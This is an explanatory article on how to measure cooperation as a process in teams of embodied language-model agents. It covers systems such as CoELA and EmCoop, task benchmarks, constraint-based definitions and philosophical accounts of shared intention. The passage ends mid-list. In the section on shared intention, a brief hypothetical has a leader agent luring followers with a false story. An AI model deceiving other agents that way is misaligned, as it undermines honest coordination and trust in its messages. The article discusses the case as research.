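# Measuring cooperation as a process in teams of embodied language-model agents

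## How teams of language-model agents talk and act

A team of embodied language-model agents is a group of programs that work together on a task in a physical or simulated world, such as tidying a house, carrying goods to a set place or mining ore in a game. Each agent uses a large language model to decide what to do. The agents plan and message one another in words, but a task advances only when an agent acts on the world, for example by picking up a plate or striking a rock. Most evaluations of such teams measure whether they finished the task. Measuring cooperation as a process means tracking the agents' messages, plans and actions throughout the task, along with their effects on the world, to see whether the agents coordinated their work.

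### From a language model to a body

A large language model produces text in reply to text. It becomes an agent when a program runs it in a loop. The program writes a description of the situation and the available actions into the model's prompt, the model replies with a choice, and the program carries out that choice, adds the result to the prompt and asks again. Szlatincsán, Ziliotto and colleagues (2026), in *Observe, Share, or Predict?*, run this kind of loop for a robot and a simulated human who share household jobs, such as moving plates from a dining table to the kitchen. At each turn the model receives a summary of the objects its agent has come across, writes out some reasoning, and names one action, such as going to a particular table or exploring a particular bedroom.

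An embodied agent acts through a body, real or simulated, with a position and limited reach. It cannot pick up a cup in the next room without first walking there. Bodies may differ in what they can do. In the household study, only the simulated human can clean, fill or pour things or switch appliances on and off. Any job that includes one of these actions therefore needs the human, however capable the robot's planner is.

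"Go to the table" is a high-level action, which the simulated world does not accept directly. Software beneath the language model breaks it into primitive actions, the smallest acts the world accepts in one step, such as moving one cell or turning a few degrees. An environment step is one tick of the world, in which every agent's primitive action takes effect. A high-level action usually spans many environment steps, depending on the distance and any obstacles, so two agents who choose their actions at the same moment will seldom finish them at the same moment. An agent's plan is its stated task together with the high-level actions it has committed to, which may be one action at a time or a whole list, depending on the system.

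Each agent also sees only part of the world, a condition known as partial observation. In *Embodied Multi-Agent Coordination by Aligning World Models Through Dialogue* (Dongre and Hakkani-Tür, 2026), two household agents start in different rooms, each with a private map of what it has seen. An agent's map is missing rooms it has not visited and objects inside closed cupboards. The map can also become outdated. If an agent has seen a cup on the table and its partner carries the cup away unseen, the agent's map still shows it on the table.

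Theory gives some reason to expect messages to help agents with separate views work together. The standard mathematical model is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, in which several agents with separate views choose actions that jointly change one world. Finding the best joint behaviour for two or more such agents is provably intractable (NEXP-complete). If the agents can pool everything they see, the problem reduces to planning for a single agent, which is still hard but needs only a polynomial amount of memory. That result assumes that messages carry the observations accurately and without a penalty for sending them. Real systems differ on the penalty. In one version of Dongre and Hakkani-Tür's experiment, sending a message uses up the agent's turn to act; in another, the agent can send a message and act in the same turn.

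### One cycle of CoELA

CoELA, short for Cooperative Embodied Language Agent, is an early design that later work has often taken as its starting point. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Building Cooperative Embodied Agents Modularly with Large Language Models*, built it around GPT-4, a model that today's have long since overtaken, but the order of its operations is still a good introduction to how these systems run. In one of their tests, two agents search a house for ten target objects, such as apples and loaves of bread, and carry as many as they can to a bed before time runs out. An agent can carry two things at once, or more if it finds a container. Each agent goes through the same cycle over and over:

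1. Perceive. The agent receives a colour image and a depth image from its own viewpoint. A vision model picks out the objects, containers and people in them and works out where they are.
2. Remember. The agent updates a map of the house, the state of the task, and the last known position of its partner. It also keeps a log of recent actions and messages, and a store of code for carrying out standard procedures.
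3. Write a message. A language model receives the goal, the current state and the recent log as text, with an instruction to be accurate, helpful and brief, and drafts something to say.
4. Plan. The language model receives much the same text again, now with a list of every high-level action possible at that moment. "Send a message", with the draft filled in, is one item on the list. The model reasons in writing and picks one.
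5. Execute. Ordinary path-finding code turns the choice into primitive actions.

The agent therefore drafts a message before deciding whether to send it. In Zhang and colleagues' worked example, the agent drafts a message but chooses to explore the living room instead of sending it, and the execution code turns this choice into a move of half a metre forward. Sending the message would have taken time that the agent could have spent searching.

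A drawback of using separate code to control an agent's body is that the language model reasons about high-level actions but gets no information about the small movements that carry them out. In one failure, an agent called Alice saw her partner Bob with a container in one hand and a target object in the other, concluded that he might not know how to use containers, and sent him instructions. The instructions were sensible and clear, but they changed nothing because Bob was already putting the object in the container.

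Later systems had agents do more of their planning together before acting. In CaPo (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), which builds on CoELA's modules, one agent drafts a long-term plan that divides up the whole task. The others criticise it until they agree or run out of discussion rounds, and the team revises it whenever an agent makes progress, such as finding a missing object. Liu and colleagues report that this raised task completion over CoELA by 16.7% with GPT-3.5 and by 4.7% with the stronger GPT-4. Discussion on this scale takes a lot of time and text, and *From Assumptions to Actions* (2026) criticises another planner of the period on these grounds because it requires dialogue before any planning. GenCoord, which Zhu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested in Minecraft, replaces conversation with a compact proposal that lists the sender's own steps and the steps it asks of its partner.

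### Three agents and a deposit of iron

The gap between talk and action is easier to see in a small example from MA-Crafter, a two-dimensional grid world. Several agents gather materials and make tools, and each tool lets them gather the next material. *EmCoop* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adapted this world to study cooperation; a later version of the paper is called COOP². The team's final goal is to mine a diamond, which requires an iron pickaxe. Making an iron pickaxe requires iron, and mining iron requires a stone pickaxe, which an agent makes at a table from one piece of wood and one of stone.

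Each agent's language model returns a plan in a fixed format that contains a task with a particular target, a list of high-level actions, and a short reason. The actions include moving, navigating to a numbered object, collecting, crafting, sharing materials, and doing nothing for a set number of steps. Messages also follow a fixed format, with recipients, content, and a reason for sending.

Whoever runs the experiment can set how many agents a resource needs at once, its participation threshold. With the threshold for iron at three, the team gets iron only if, in a single environment step, at least three agents

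- stand within one cell of the deposit,
- each hold a stone pickaxe, and
- all perform the collect action.

Distance here is the number of horizontal and vertical moves, so an agent standing diagonally next to the iron is two cells away and does not count. When the conditions hold, every participating agent with room in its bag receives iron.

Suppose three agents have discussed this and agreed, politely and in complete sentences, to mine the iron together. They can still come away with none. The likeliest reason is timing. All three adopt the same plan, to navigate to the deposit and then collect, but they set out from different places:

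| Environment step | Agent 0 | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agents collecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | collects | walking | walking | 1 |
| 41 | leaves for coal | walking | walking | 0 |
| 42 | walking to coal | collects | walking | 1 |
| 43 | walking to coal | collects | collects | 2 |

Agent 0 arrived first, got nothing, reached the end of its plan and made a new one. All the agents kept to the agreement as worded. The agreement had no instruction to wait, although every agent receives rules that include waiting as a way to synchronise.

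The wrong tool can cause trouble even when the timing is perfect. Agent 2 has truthfully told the others that it has a pickaxe. All three agents stand in the right cells and collect in the same step, but only two count as qualified because Agent 2's pickaxe is wooden.

The agents may instead mean different things by the same words. Each sees only its own surroundings, and the map has two iron deposits. Agents 0 and 1 wait beside one deposit and Agent 2 waits beside the other, all ready to collect "the iron" at step 60. Each deposit has an identity number, and including it in a message would have prevented the misunderstanding.

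Yang and colleagues found similar trouble in real transcripts from teams in which a leader directs the others. When tasks needed several agents at once, the leader saw that the agents had to coordinate but could not work out how to get them to do it. Sometimes it sent agents to different tasks when one task needed them all. The messages showed that the leader knew about the requirement, but only the agents' positions, tools and actions could show whether the team had met it.

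### Why a success rate is not enough

The usual score for a team is its success rate, the share of attempts in which it completed the task. This is easy to compute and measures something people care about. But Yang and colleagues object that existing evaluations tend to presume cooperation contributed to success without measuring it separately, and a success rate can overstate or understate how well a team cooperated.

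A team may succeed through one agent's work. In the easy setting of MA-Crafter, every resource has a participation threshold of one, and the whole team wins as soon as any member collects a diamond. One agent could gather the wood, make every tool and mine the diamond while the other two only sent encouraging messages, and the team would still get a full score. Even when a team scores well and talks a lot, the conversation may not have helped. When Zhang and colleagues switched off messages between two CoELA agents, they saw no significant drop in performance.

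Team scores, such as a pair's success rate, can also hide an uneven division of labour. In the household study by Szlatincsán and colleagues, where the agents sent no messages, the robot usually finished its share first and the simulated human went on working alone.

A team can just as easily work well together and still fail. A team that makes three stone pickaxes, meets at the iron and collects it in one step, but runs out of time before reaching the diamond, scores zero, the same as a team that never left its starting point. Partial credit for completed subtasks separates these two cases, but it doesn't show who did the work or whether any agent relied on another.

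Zhu and colleagues describe a subtler case in Minecraft. One agent sees an order for a crafting table, but only its partner can see which of them is assigned to build it. The first agent should hand over planks if the partner is the assigned builder, or the finished table if the first agent is. A pair can agree on the planks, deliver them, build the table and put it in the right chest, and still fail because the wrong agent built it. Their software therefore checks separately whether the agents formed a commitment, whether they fulfilled it, and whether the original task succeeded. A pair that fails only the last check has worked together well on a mistaken assignment, and needs a different remedy from a pair that never agreed.

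Dongre and Hakkani-Tür found that a team's success rate can fall while another sign of coordination improves. On 80 household episodes, two agents running Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model, succeeded 71% of the time in silence and 53% when they could use a turn to talk. When both agents were choosing an action, the rate at which they chose the same action on the same object fell from 94% in silence to under 2% with talking. Taken alone, the two measures would lead to opposite conclusions about whether talking helped the teamwork. The the second measure is narrow, since two agents can avoid duplicating each other and still both do something useless.

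To find out what had gone wrong, the researchers compared the messages with what each agent had seen. Between 60% and 69% of the objects mentioned were ones that neither agent had observed when the message was sent. These mentions may explain what went wrong, and the researchers could not have inferred that from the success rate or the conflict rate. The explanation remains an inference, because some of the mentions may have been forecasts rather than inventions, and the researchers did not rerun the experiment without them to see whether success recovered.

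## Defining cooperation as a process

A definition of cooperation as a process must state what happens between agents from when they take up a task until they finish it or give up. Computer scientists, philosophers and psychologists wrote such definitions decades before language-model agents existed. These definitions differ mainly in how much they base cooperation on the agents' intentions and how much on their actions.

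### Older accounts of acting together

In cooperative distributed problem solving, several programs work on a problem that none of them has the information or skill to solve alone. For example, programs attached to separate sensors might each follow a vehicle over a short stretch of road and swap their partial tracks until they have the whole route. Yang and colleagues cite this tradition, including Edmund Durfee's 1993 work, for the view that cooperation is an interaction extended over time. Timing matters because a partial track helps the other programs only if it arrives while they can still use it.

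A theory of teamwork from around 1990 concentrates on how a commitment ends. Agents have a joint persistent goal when they mutually believe that they have not yet reached the goal and that they all want to. (A mutual belief is one that each agent holds, believes the others hold, and so on.) They have to keep the goal until they mutually believe that it has been achieved, is impossible, or no longer has a reason behind it. An agent that privately discovers that the goal is impossible may stop working towards it, but then takes on the goal of letting the others know. In the iron example, if Agent 0 left for the coal without telling the others, it broke the joint commitment, and the others kept walking towards iron that two agents could not mine.

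Over the same period, computer scientists developed the theory of SharedPlans, which describes how a group fills in an incomplete plan. Agents can agree to do something together before they know all the steps. They then have to choose a method and assign each step to an agent or subgroup that can carry it out. An agent doesn't need to know how its partner will do its part, as long as it believes the partner can. Each agent also intends that the whole activity succeed, which gives it a reason to help the others and stay out of their way. By this account, the agents' agreement to mine iron together was a partial plan, and they never settled when they would all collect.

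In philosophy, *Shared Cooperative Activity* (Bratman, 1999) uses the example of two people singing a duet. Each tries to respond to the other's intentions and actions, knowing that the other is doing the same. *A Reading of Michael E. Bratman's Shared Cooperative Activity* (Hoffman, 2003) lists this mutual responsiveness as one of three features of Bratman's account, along with commitment to the joint activity and commitment to supporting each other in it.

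Underneath these features is a shared intention, which Bratman (2022), in *A Planning Theory of Acting Together*, builds out of the intentions of individuals. Two people share an intention to travel to Boston together when

1. each intends that they travel there together;
2. each intends that this come about partly through the other's intention, which rules out throwing the other person into the trunk of a car;
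3. each intends that they do it through sub-plans that mesh and by responding to each other along the way;
4. each will keep the intention, other things being equal, only as long as the other does;
5. all of this is largely out in the open between them.

Sub-plans mesh when the people can carry them all out together. If two people both intend to paint a house, but one intends to paint it yellow and the other blue, their sub-plans do not mesh. The fourth condition means that the intention can change over time, because if one person changes their mind, the other no longer has a reason to continue.

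An influential scheme from psychology describes human work teams as alternating between transition phases, in which they review what they have done and plan what comes next, and action phases, in which they do the work, track progress and back one another up. The scheme also distinguishes what members do from conditions such as trust, which result from their actions and affect later ones. An agent that stops to discuss a plan and then carries it out alternates in much the same way, though often within a few seconds.

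Most of these accounts depend on beliefs and intentions. An experimenter can read what language-model agents write in their plans and messages, but treating that text as evidence of what they believe or intend is a further step. Agents may also have the right intentions and still fail to work together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Shared Agency* points out that Bratman's account of shared intention seems to allow people to share one even if they fail utterly to make their sub-plans mesh. For example, three agents can all intend to mine the iron together but never strike it at the same time.

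### The definition in EmCoop and COOP²

Yang and colleagues build their definition around the task. For each task, such as collecting iron from a particular deposit, they keep track of four things:

- the state of the task, for example whether the team has collected the iron;
- the participating agents, who in COOP² are the agents whose stated plans name the task;
- the agents' capabilities, such as their tools, skills and room for carrying things (EmCoop also includes where each agent stands and which primitive action it is performing);
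- the cooperative constraints, which are conditions on several agents together that must hold before the task can advance.

Cooperation on the task is the way these four change from one environment step to the next while the task is active. With *x* for the state of the task, *I* for the participating agents, *Z* for their capabilities and *C* for the constraints, it is the sequence

(*x*ₜ, *I*ₜ, *Z*ₜ, *C*ₜ) for every step *t* from the start of the task to its end.

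Yang and colleagues keep messages in a log separate from this sequence and then relate the two, which takes some care because agents talk and act on different clocks. Leaving messages out of the definition keeps a team from counting as more cooperative simply for talking more, and it lets researchers ask whether the talk helped.

The constraints come in four types:

| Type | General form | For the iron |
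|---|---|---|
| Temporal | The agents act, or finish, within a certain time window | All three perform the collect action in the same step |
| Spatial | The agents are near the target or near each other | All three stand within one cell of the deposit |
| Participation or capability | Enough agents with the right abilities take part | Three agents take part, each with a stone pickaxe |
| Dependency | Earlier tasks are complete and other prerequisites are in place | The team has made stone pickaxes |

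Yang and colleagues apply the same types in CUBE, a grid world in which agents push blocks to a goal area. A block of weight three moves only if three agents push it from the same side in the same step. They treat each side of a block as a separate task, so an agent pushing from the left and an agent pushing from the right do not count as partners, even though both are pushing the same block.

Pickaxes appear in two rows of the table above, and COOP² classifies them as a capability in its summary of the constraints but as a dependency in the text explaining them. If Agent 2 arrives at the iron with a wooden pickaxe, one researcher could record a capability failure and another a dependency failure, and their totals would then show different weaknesses for the same team. A workable rule is to use dependency for whether the team has made the pickaxes and capability for whether each agent is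 holding one. If Agent 1 has two stone pickaxes and Agent 2 has none, the dependency is met but the capability constraint is not, so the team needs to share a pickaxe rather than make another.

In EmCoop, each constraint is either true or false at each step, and a task can advance only when the dependency, spatial, temporal and participation constraints are all true. To check participation, the published formula makes three separate counts, of the agents who are close enough, the agents who have the right tool and the agents who are performing the right action. Each count has to reach the participation threshold. This works when the task needs the whole team, but it can go wrong in a larger one. Here are four agents at an iron deposit with a threshold of three:

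| Agent | Within one cell | Has a stone pickaxe | Collecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | yes | no | yes |
| 1 | yes | yes | no |
| 2 | yes | yes | yes |
| 3 | no | yes | yes |
| Total | 3 | 3 | 3 |

All three totals reach the threshold, so the formula gives "true". But the game requires the same agents to meet all three conditions, and only Agent 2 does, so this team would get no iron. A correct formula counts the agents who meet every condition and compares that number with the threshold.

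COOP² replaces true and false with a probability that each constraint is met. At one step of one run, an agent either is or isn't within a cell of the iron, so in practice the probability has to describe a set of comparable attempts. For instance, the COOP² traces for MA-Crafter show how often teams satisfied the constraints when they tried to collect something, averaged over five runs. Probabilities suit comparisons between teams because language-model agents behave differently each time, and a single failure may be bad luck.

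Replacing true-or-false values with probabilities loses information, however. Suppose two teams each meet the spatial constraint in five of ten attempts and the temporal constraint in five of ten, with everything else in order. The first team meets both constraints in the same five attempts and collects iron five times, while the second never meets both in the same attempt and collects none. Both teams have a probability of one half for each constraint. Multiplying these gives a quarter, which is the right estimate only if the two kinds of failure are independent, and they seldom will be when one late agent can cause both. The true-or-false record of each attempt distinguishes the two teams, so it is worth saving even when the published result is a probability.

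### The definition applied to the iron

The failed attempt at the iron looks like this when the agents' plans and the conditions are set side by side. The numbers are those of the agents, all three of whom have stone pickaxes:

| Environment step | Plan names this deposit | Within one cell | Has a stone pickaxe | Collecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0, 1, 2 | 0 | 0, 1, 2 | 0 |
| 42 | 1, 2 | 1 | 0, 1, 2 | 1 |
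| 43 | 1, 2 | 1, 2 | 0, 1, 2 | 1, 2 |

The attempt failed at step 41, when Agent 0 adopted a new plan and the number of participants dropped from three to two. After that, the team could not get the iron unless somebody brought Agent 0 back. The position and action columns still improve between steps 42 and 43, so anyone who looked only at those would think the team was getting closer. If Agent 0 had waited for three steps and Agent 1 for one, all three would have collected the iron at step 43.

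EmCoop's true-or-false values do not show this movement because the spatial and temporal constraints are false at all three steps, whether one or two agents are at the deposit. A graded score, such as the average shortfall that COOP² calls a violation deficit, can show the difference. With either kind of score, readers would also need the agents' plans to find the reason for the failure.

Using stated plans to decide who is participating can include agents that aren't taking part and miss others that are. An agent that plans to work on the iron but gets stuck behind a lake counts as a participant for as long as the plan lasts. A passing agent that sees two others at the deposit and joins them may not count if its plan is still for another task. A researcher can catch both cases by comparing a list of the agents that have said they will take part with a list of those that are taking part.

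### Agents who meet the constraints by coincidence

Under this definition, it does not matter why the agents met a constraint. Three agents who have never communicated or paid attention to one another might all reach the iron at the same step and collect it. They would satisfy every condition, but it would be odd to call this cooperation. Bratman makes the same point with two people who paint a house, neither knowing what the other is doing. Salomone-Sehr, in *Cooperation*, gives the example of two people who pick up plastic bottles on the same beach. They have the same purpose, but they are coordinated only if their activities interlock, so that what one does depends in some relevant way on what the other does.

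The agents depend on one another for the iron, since none of them gets any unless all three are there. But the objection concerns their choices, which interlock only if Agent 0 waits because Agent 2 is late and would act differently if Agent 2 were already there.

One reply is that a team that keeps succeeding is probably not doing so by chance, because coincidences become less likely as conditions get stricter and successes more frequent. If three agents each strike the deposit once, at a step chosen independently and at random from the same ten, they will all choose the same step one time in a hundred, and will do so at two deposits in a row one time in ten thousand.

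This reply is weaker for language-model agents than for people, because agents that run on the same model tend to make the same choices. The silent pairs in Dongre and Hakkani-Tür's household experiment usually did, which got in the way because they needed to divide the work. But if an iron deposit needs several agents at once, three copies of a model could converge on the nearest one because they reason alike, and this would look like excellent teamwork even if none of them took account of the others.

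A lack of messages doesn't prove that agents succeeded by coincidence either. In Yang and colleagues' results for CUBE, a team of three agents running GPT-5.4-mini scored 3.0 without sending any messages, the same as a team with a leader that sent 54. CUBE gives each agent the positions of all the others, so the silent agents may have lined up behind a block by watching one another, which would still be cooperation.

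The better reply is to treat the fact that a team met the constraints as something to explain. The definition identifies the moments when agents jointly did what a task required. An experimenter can then test whether they did so because of one another, for example by delaying one agent and seeing whether the others wait. Until someone has run such a test, it is safer to conclude that the team met the constraints than that it cooperated.

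### Whether cooperation needs a shared intention

The definition also doesn't mention shared intention, which the philosopher Kirk Ludwig considers the one thing all cooperation has in common. As Fiebich summarises his position in *Minimal Cooperation and Shared Agency*, Ludwig starts with full cooperation and removes features to see which are unnecessary. People can cooperate while in conflict, as opponents in a game do, and without giving their full effort, as workers do in a slowdown. They can even sing a duet without being willing to help if the other falters. But according to Ludwig, they cannot cooperate unless each intends to contribute, with the others, to a shared goal.

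Salomone-Sehr argues that people can cooperate without a shared intention. Workers on a large firm's assembly line can cooperate with one another and with their boss even if they care nothing for the firm's profits and don't know what their own part is for. They only need to do what their roles require, provided the roles fit together. The argument also applies outside formal organisations. For example, a climber at a gym follows a friend's unwanted advice about which hold to grab, mainly to avoid upsetting her. She plans to teach him, and he plays the learner's part in her plan without adopting the plan as his own.

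Katherine Ritchie, another philosopher in Fiebich's collection, reaches a similar conclusion about large groups, whose members may not know each other or even the group's goal. In Ritchie's example, a spy network, the members' work is cooperative because they have roles in an organised structure that has a goal. Teams of language-model agents with a leader are more like these groups than like a duet. In EmCoop, followers in such a team are prompted to wait for the leader's directives, acknowledge them and carry out tasks that support the team. A follower that did exactly this would be cooperating by Ritchie's standard, whether or not it had anything that could properly be called an intention.

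Bratman's account leaves some room for a definition of cooperation without shared intentions. His early work presented conditions of this kind as necessary and sufficient, but he now claims only that they are sufficient. He allows that other psychological mechanisms could also coordinate the participants' actions and plans and give them a framework for bargaining and deliberating together. An experimenter can look for this coordination, bargaining and deliberation in a team's messages and plans, even if the question about intention has no answer. For example, the experimenter can check whether agents adjust their plans when a partner's plan changes and whether they settle conflicts before acting.

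Salomone-Sehr's alternative to shared intention poses a harder problem for the definition. He argues that people cooperate when their activities interlock in the service of a common purpose and none of them undermines another's agency, for example by coercion or exploitation. A leader that lured two followers to the deposit with a false story about a monster would meet every constraint and get the iron, but by Salomone-Sehr's standard this would be coordination without cooperation. Ludwig would disagree, since he holds that minimal cooperation is compatible with coercion. The constraints hold whether or not the leader lies, so distinguishing the two cases requires checking the messages for deception. The problem may be mostly theoretical for agents that all have the same goal and no reason to deceive one another, but it would become practical if agents in a team worked for different people.

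### Help that no constraint covers

Much of what makes an agent a good teammate happens outside the task. An agent might explore the far side of the map and report where the diamonds are, give its partner the wood it needs for a pickaxe, or restore its own food and energy early so that it doesn't hold the others up later. EmCoop also instructs agents to work with no more partners than a task needs, so if three agents are enough to mine the iron, a fourth is right to stay away. The constraints on mining the iron don't cover any of these choices, and the helpful agent may not be among the task's participants.

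One could defend leaving willingness to help out of the definition, because cooperation does not require it. Salomone-Sehr imagines a competition in which singers perform duets but judges score them individually. The singers have no wish to help each other, yet they cooperate. This example addresses what cooperation is, but it is less helpful for judging which of two teams cooperates better, because a team whose members do more for one another could get the same score as a team whose members do the minimum.

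The definition could be improved here. Yang and colleagues leave their list of constraint types open, so researchers can add to it, and they record changes in the agents' capabilities. When Agent 1 gives Agent 2 a piece of wood and Agent 2 turns it into a pickaxe, the pickaxe is recorded as a change in Agent 2's capabilities. To credit Agent 1, the researcher has to trace the wood back through the log to the action that handed it over. This is the simplest form of interdependence, in which one agent's action creates a condition that another agent's later action needs. It is straightforward to trace for objects but much harder for information, because an agent that hears where the diamonds are might have found them anyway.

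### What a process measure has to capture

Taken together, the definition and the objections to it give six requirements for any measure of cooperation as a process.

- It has to preserve order in time. In the iron example, the useful fact was that Agent 0 changed its plan before the others arrived. A total for the whole run, such as "three agents attempted to collect iron", would be the same if they had all attempted it together and succeeded.

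- It has to connect talk with action. EmCoop offers a natural place to look, because a message interrupts the agent that receives it, and the agent then decides whether to resume its plan or make a new one. A message that leads to a new plan may have changed what the agent does. One that leads it to resume may have been useless, or may have confirmed that the plan was right.

- It has to check joint conditions jointly, on the same agents at the same step. The four agents with three separate totals of three show what happens otherwise.

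- It has to show where agents depend on one another. The CUBE results list a dependency violation of 0.00 for all twelve combinations of team size, model and communication structure. Blocks can get in each other's way there, and EmCoop's own advice to agents is to clear lighter blocks first if they are in front of heavier ones. A row of zeros may therefore mean only that the scoring has no dependency to check, and it is no evidence that the agents were good at handling one.

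- It has to include cost. In CUBE, a six-agent team with a leader, running GPT-5.4-mini, sent 126 messages, suffered 97 interruptions and scored nothing. A silent team of the same size and model scored 3.0. These figures appear to come from one run each, so they say little about leaders in general, but a measure that gave credit for every message would have ranked the two teams the wrong way round.

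- It has to take account of the opportunity to cooperate. EmCoop's hard setting requires three agents for stone and four for iron, and Yang and colleagues tested it with teams of two and three. By those thresholds, a team of two could never mine stone and a team of three could never mine iron, however well its members worked together. The researchers found that teams met the participation constraint much less often in the hard setting and took this as confirmation that it demands more cooperation. At least part of the drop must come from tasks that no team of that size could have done. In COOP² the threshold for iron is three, which gives a team of three a chance to succeed and makes its failures informative.

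## Choosing tasks that tell joint work from solo work

Measuring cooperation starts with the choice of task, and in particular with what a single agent could achieve on it.

### Required and optional cooperation

Cooperation is required when no agent can finish a task alone, and optional when one could. This distinction comes from research on automated planning by Zhang, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2016). *Who is Helping Whom?* (Biswas, Palod et al., 2025) applies it to Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks put onions in a pot, wait for the soup and serve it. In one kitchen, a counter separates the cooks. Only one can reach the onions and dishes, and only the other can reach the pots, so neither can make soup alone. In a second kitchen, both cooks can reach everything. Passing onions across the central counter is quicker than carrying them around it, but one cook could still do all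 the work.

Biswas and colleagues describe cooperation as required when all team members must take part. For two agents, this is the same as saying that neither can do the task alone. The two conditions differ for larger teams, because a task that needs two agents out of six is beyond any one of them but leaves four free to do something else.

When a team finishes a task that requires cooperation, more than one agent must have contributed, whereas one agent could mine a diamond alone while the others only sent messages. The agents' contributions may still have fit together by chance, and success doesn't show whether they would have worked together if they'd had the choice. Failure is also hard to interpret. If a team fails to make soup, the agents may have cooperated badly or may not know how to make it.

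A task with optional cooperation can show whether agents notice that working together would help, but the final score doesn't measure this. Working separately can also be the right choice, as when two agents looking for a cup search different rooms.

### Participation thresholds in MA-Crafter and CUBE

The simplest way to make cooperation required is to raise the participation threshold. In CUBE, where a block's weight is its threshold, the same block can be a different kind of task for different teams:

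| Block weight | Team of two | Team of three | Team of six |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Optional | Optional | Optional |
| 2 | Needs both agents | Needs two, leaving one free | Three blocks can move at once |
| 3 | Impossible | Needs all three | Two blocks can move at once |
| 4 | Impossible | Impossible | Needs four, leaving two free |

A threshold equal to the size of the team tests whether everyone can get to the same place and act together. With a lower threshold, the agents must also decide who should go. In a team of three facing a block of weight two, all three agents may turn up, or each may leave the job to the other two.

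MA-Crafter also requires preparation, since agents must first progress through a chain of resources and tools to reach the more valuable tasks. CUBE is therefore better for studying position and timing alone, and MA-Crafter is better for studying whether agents help one another prepare for a joint task.

Both worlds offer many tasks at once and give more points for those with more or harder constraints. The agents choose which to attempt and may avoid those that need cooperation. Yang and colleagues found that smaller models working without messages often kept gathering whatever was close by, especially wood, instead of moving up the chain. A team's total score depends on both these choices and its skill at joint tasks. Listing attempts and successes separately for each threshold would show whether a team tried the joint tasks and failed or never tried them.

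### Two kitchens and one recipe

Tasks can also require cooperation by giving agents different equipment or different knowledge. *Collab-Overcooked* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does both. Alice, the assistant, has the ingredients, the dishes, a chopping board and a blender. Bob, the chef, has a pot, an oven and the place to deliver finished orders. They share only a counter, and only Bob has the recipe.

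For baked pumpkin soup, Alice has to cut a pumpkin on the chopping board and leave the slices on the counter. Bob bakes the slices, then cooks them in the pot. Alice also has to put a dish on the counter so that Bob can fill it and deliver the soup. The handovers are necessary because the equipment is separated, and the cooks have a reason to talk because Alice doesn't have the recipe and must find out what Bob needs. A participation threshold alone doesn't give agents a reason to talk, as the silent teams in CUBE showed.

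Bob must write each request as an explicit action, such as asking Alice to pick up a pumpkin from the dispenser. An experimenter can then check separately whether Bob asked for the right thing and whether Alice did it. But Bob, who knows the recipe, makes most of the requests, so the tasks are a much weaker test of whether an agent in Alice's position would take the initiative.

Sun and colleagues divided 30 tasks into six levels by the smallest number of collaborative actions a task needs, which rises from 2 to 17. Pumpkin soup is at the third level and needs seven such actions, all of them Alice's. Ten human volunteers, working in pairs with the same information as the agents, performed almost perfectly at every level. Testing people in this way is useful for any new set of tasks because their success shows that a team's failures do not come from impossible orders.

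The levels do not isolate cooperation, however, because recipes with more collaborative actions are also longer. In tests at the third level, models did well on the first collaborative action and worse on later ones. When Sun and colleagues rewrote the recipe so that a later action came first, most of the decline disappeared. The models seem to have had trouble keeping their place in a long recipe, a skill that a cook working alone would also need.

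### Requirements that agents discover by trying

In all these tasks, the agents can know from the start that they need each other. In HiddenCoop, however, a set of household tasks from *Discovery-Probability Graph Planning for Embodied Agents in Tasks with Hidden Cooperation Requirements* (Cai, Chen and colleagues, 2026), two agents have to find objects and take them to a set place. Some kinds of object need both agents, but nothing in their appearance shows it, so an agent may find out only when it tries to move one.

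An agent learns whether an object needs two agents by trying to pick it up alone. The attempt fails if the object needs two. An attempt from too far away also fails, but doesn't show how many agents are needed. The requirement is the same for every object of that kind for the rest of the episode, and the partner learns it only from its own attempt or from a message. To move a two-agent object, both agents must grasp it together, stay close while carrying it and release it together. Neither can carry anything else at the same time.

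Each episode comes in two versions, with the same house, starting positions and goals. In the ordinary version, one agent can carry any of the objects. In the cooperative version, about half of the objects need two agents to carry them. The agents don't know which version they are in. Because everything else is the same, the difference in results comes from the need to cooperate.

Cai and colleagues built 50 such pairs in C-WAH, where agents receive a list of the objects they can see, and 24 in TDW-MAT, where they receive images. They tested five planning methods, all using GPT-4o-mini, an older model. CoELA is the design from the first section, PCE is the planner from *From Assumptions to Actions*, and DPGP is Cai and colleagues' own. The table gives the percentage of episodes that each method completed within 200 simulated seconds in C-WAH and 20 in TDW-MAT:

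| Method | C-WAH, ordinary | C-WAH, cooperative | TDW-MAT, ordinary | TDW-MAT, cooperative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoELA | 99.3 | 84.0 | 62.5 | 25.0 |
| CoTS | 99.3 | 42.7 | 70.8 | 25.0 |
| REVECA | 100.0 | 68.0 | 66.7 | 37.5 |
| PCE | 100.0 | 76.0 | 83.3 | 45.8 |
| DPGP | 100.0 | 99.3 | 70.8 | 58.3 |

The five methods score almost the same on ordinary C-WAH episodes but differ by more than 50 percentage points on cooperative ones. In TDW-MAT, PCE does best on ordinary episodes and DPGP does best on cooperative ones. However, the cooperative TDW-MAT results come from a single run of 24 episodes, in which DPGP succeeded 14 times and PCE 11 times.

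DPGP's 99.3% is weak evidence that language-model agents can cooperate by talking. Its language model mainly estimates how many objects remain to be found and where they probably are. Conventional search code then works out a joint plan for both agents, and the planning agent sends the other agent its share. In C-WAH, DPGP used about 7,000 tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) per episode, against 112,000 or more for the other methods. The result shows that good planning software can handle hidden requirements with little negotiation between the agents.

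Even a perfect team would show some of the drop between versions, because two agents can carry two ordinary objects at the same time but have to meet at each heavy object and carry the two in turn. With a limit of 600 seconds in C-WAH, CoELA completed every cooperative episode and every other method completed at least 90%, so most of the failures at 200 seconds happened because teams were too slow. A third version of each episode, with the joint-carrying requirement announced at the start, would separate the time teams spend discovering the requirement from the time joint carrying takes.

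### Counting joint work when it is optional

When one agent could do everything, an experimenter has to look for cooperation in the actions themselves. Biswas and colleagues do this by searching a finished run for interdependence. They describe each action in STRIPS, a planning notation from 1971 that lists the facts that must be true before an action, the facts it makes true and the facts it makes false. The count then goes as follows:

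1. Find two actions by different agents in which the earlier one makes a fact true that the later one needs. The agent that acts first is the giver, the other is the receiver, and the fact concerns some object.
2. Follow the object to the end of the run. Its final state has to be part of the team's goal.
3. Check that the object did not go back and forth. The giver must not get it back later in the same state, and the receiver must not have had it in that state before.

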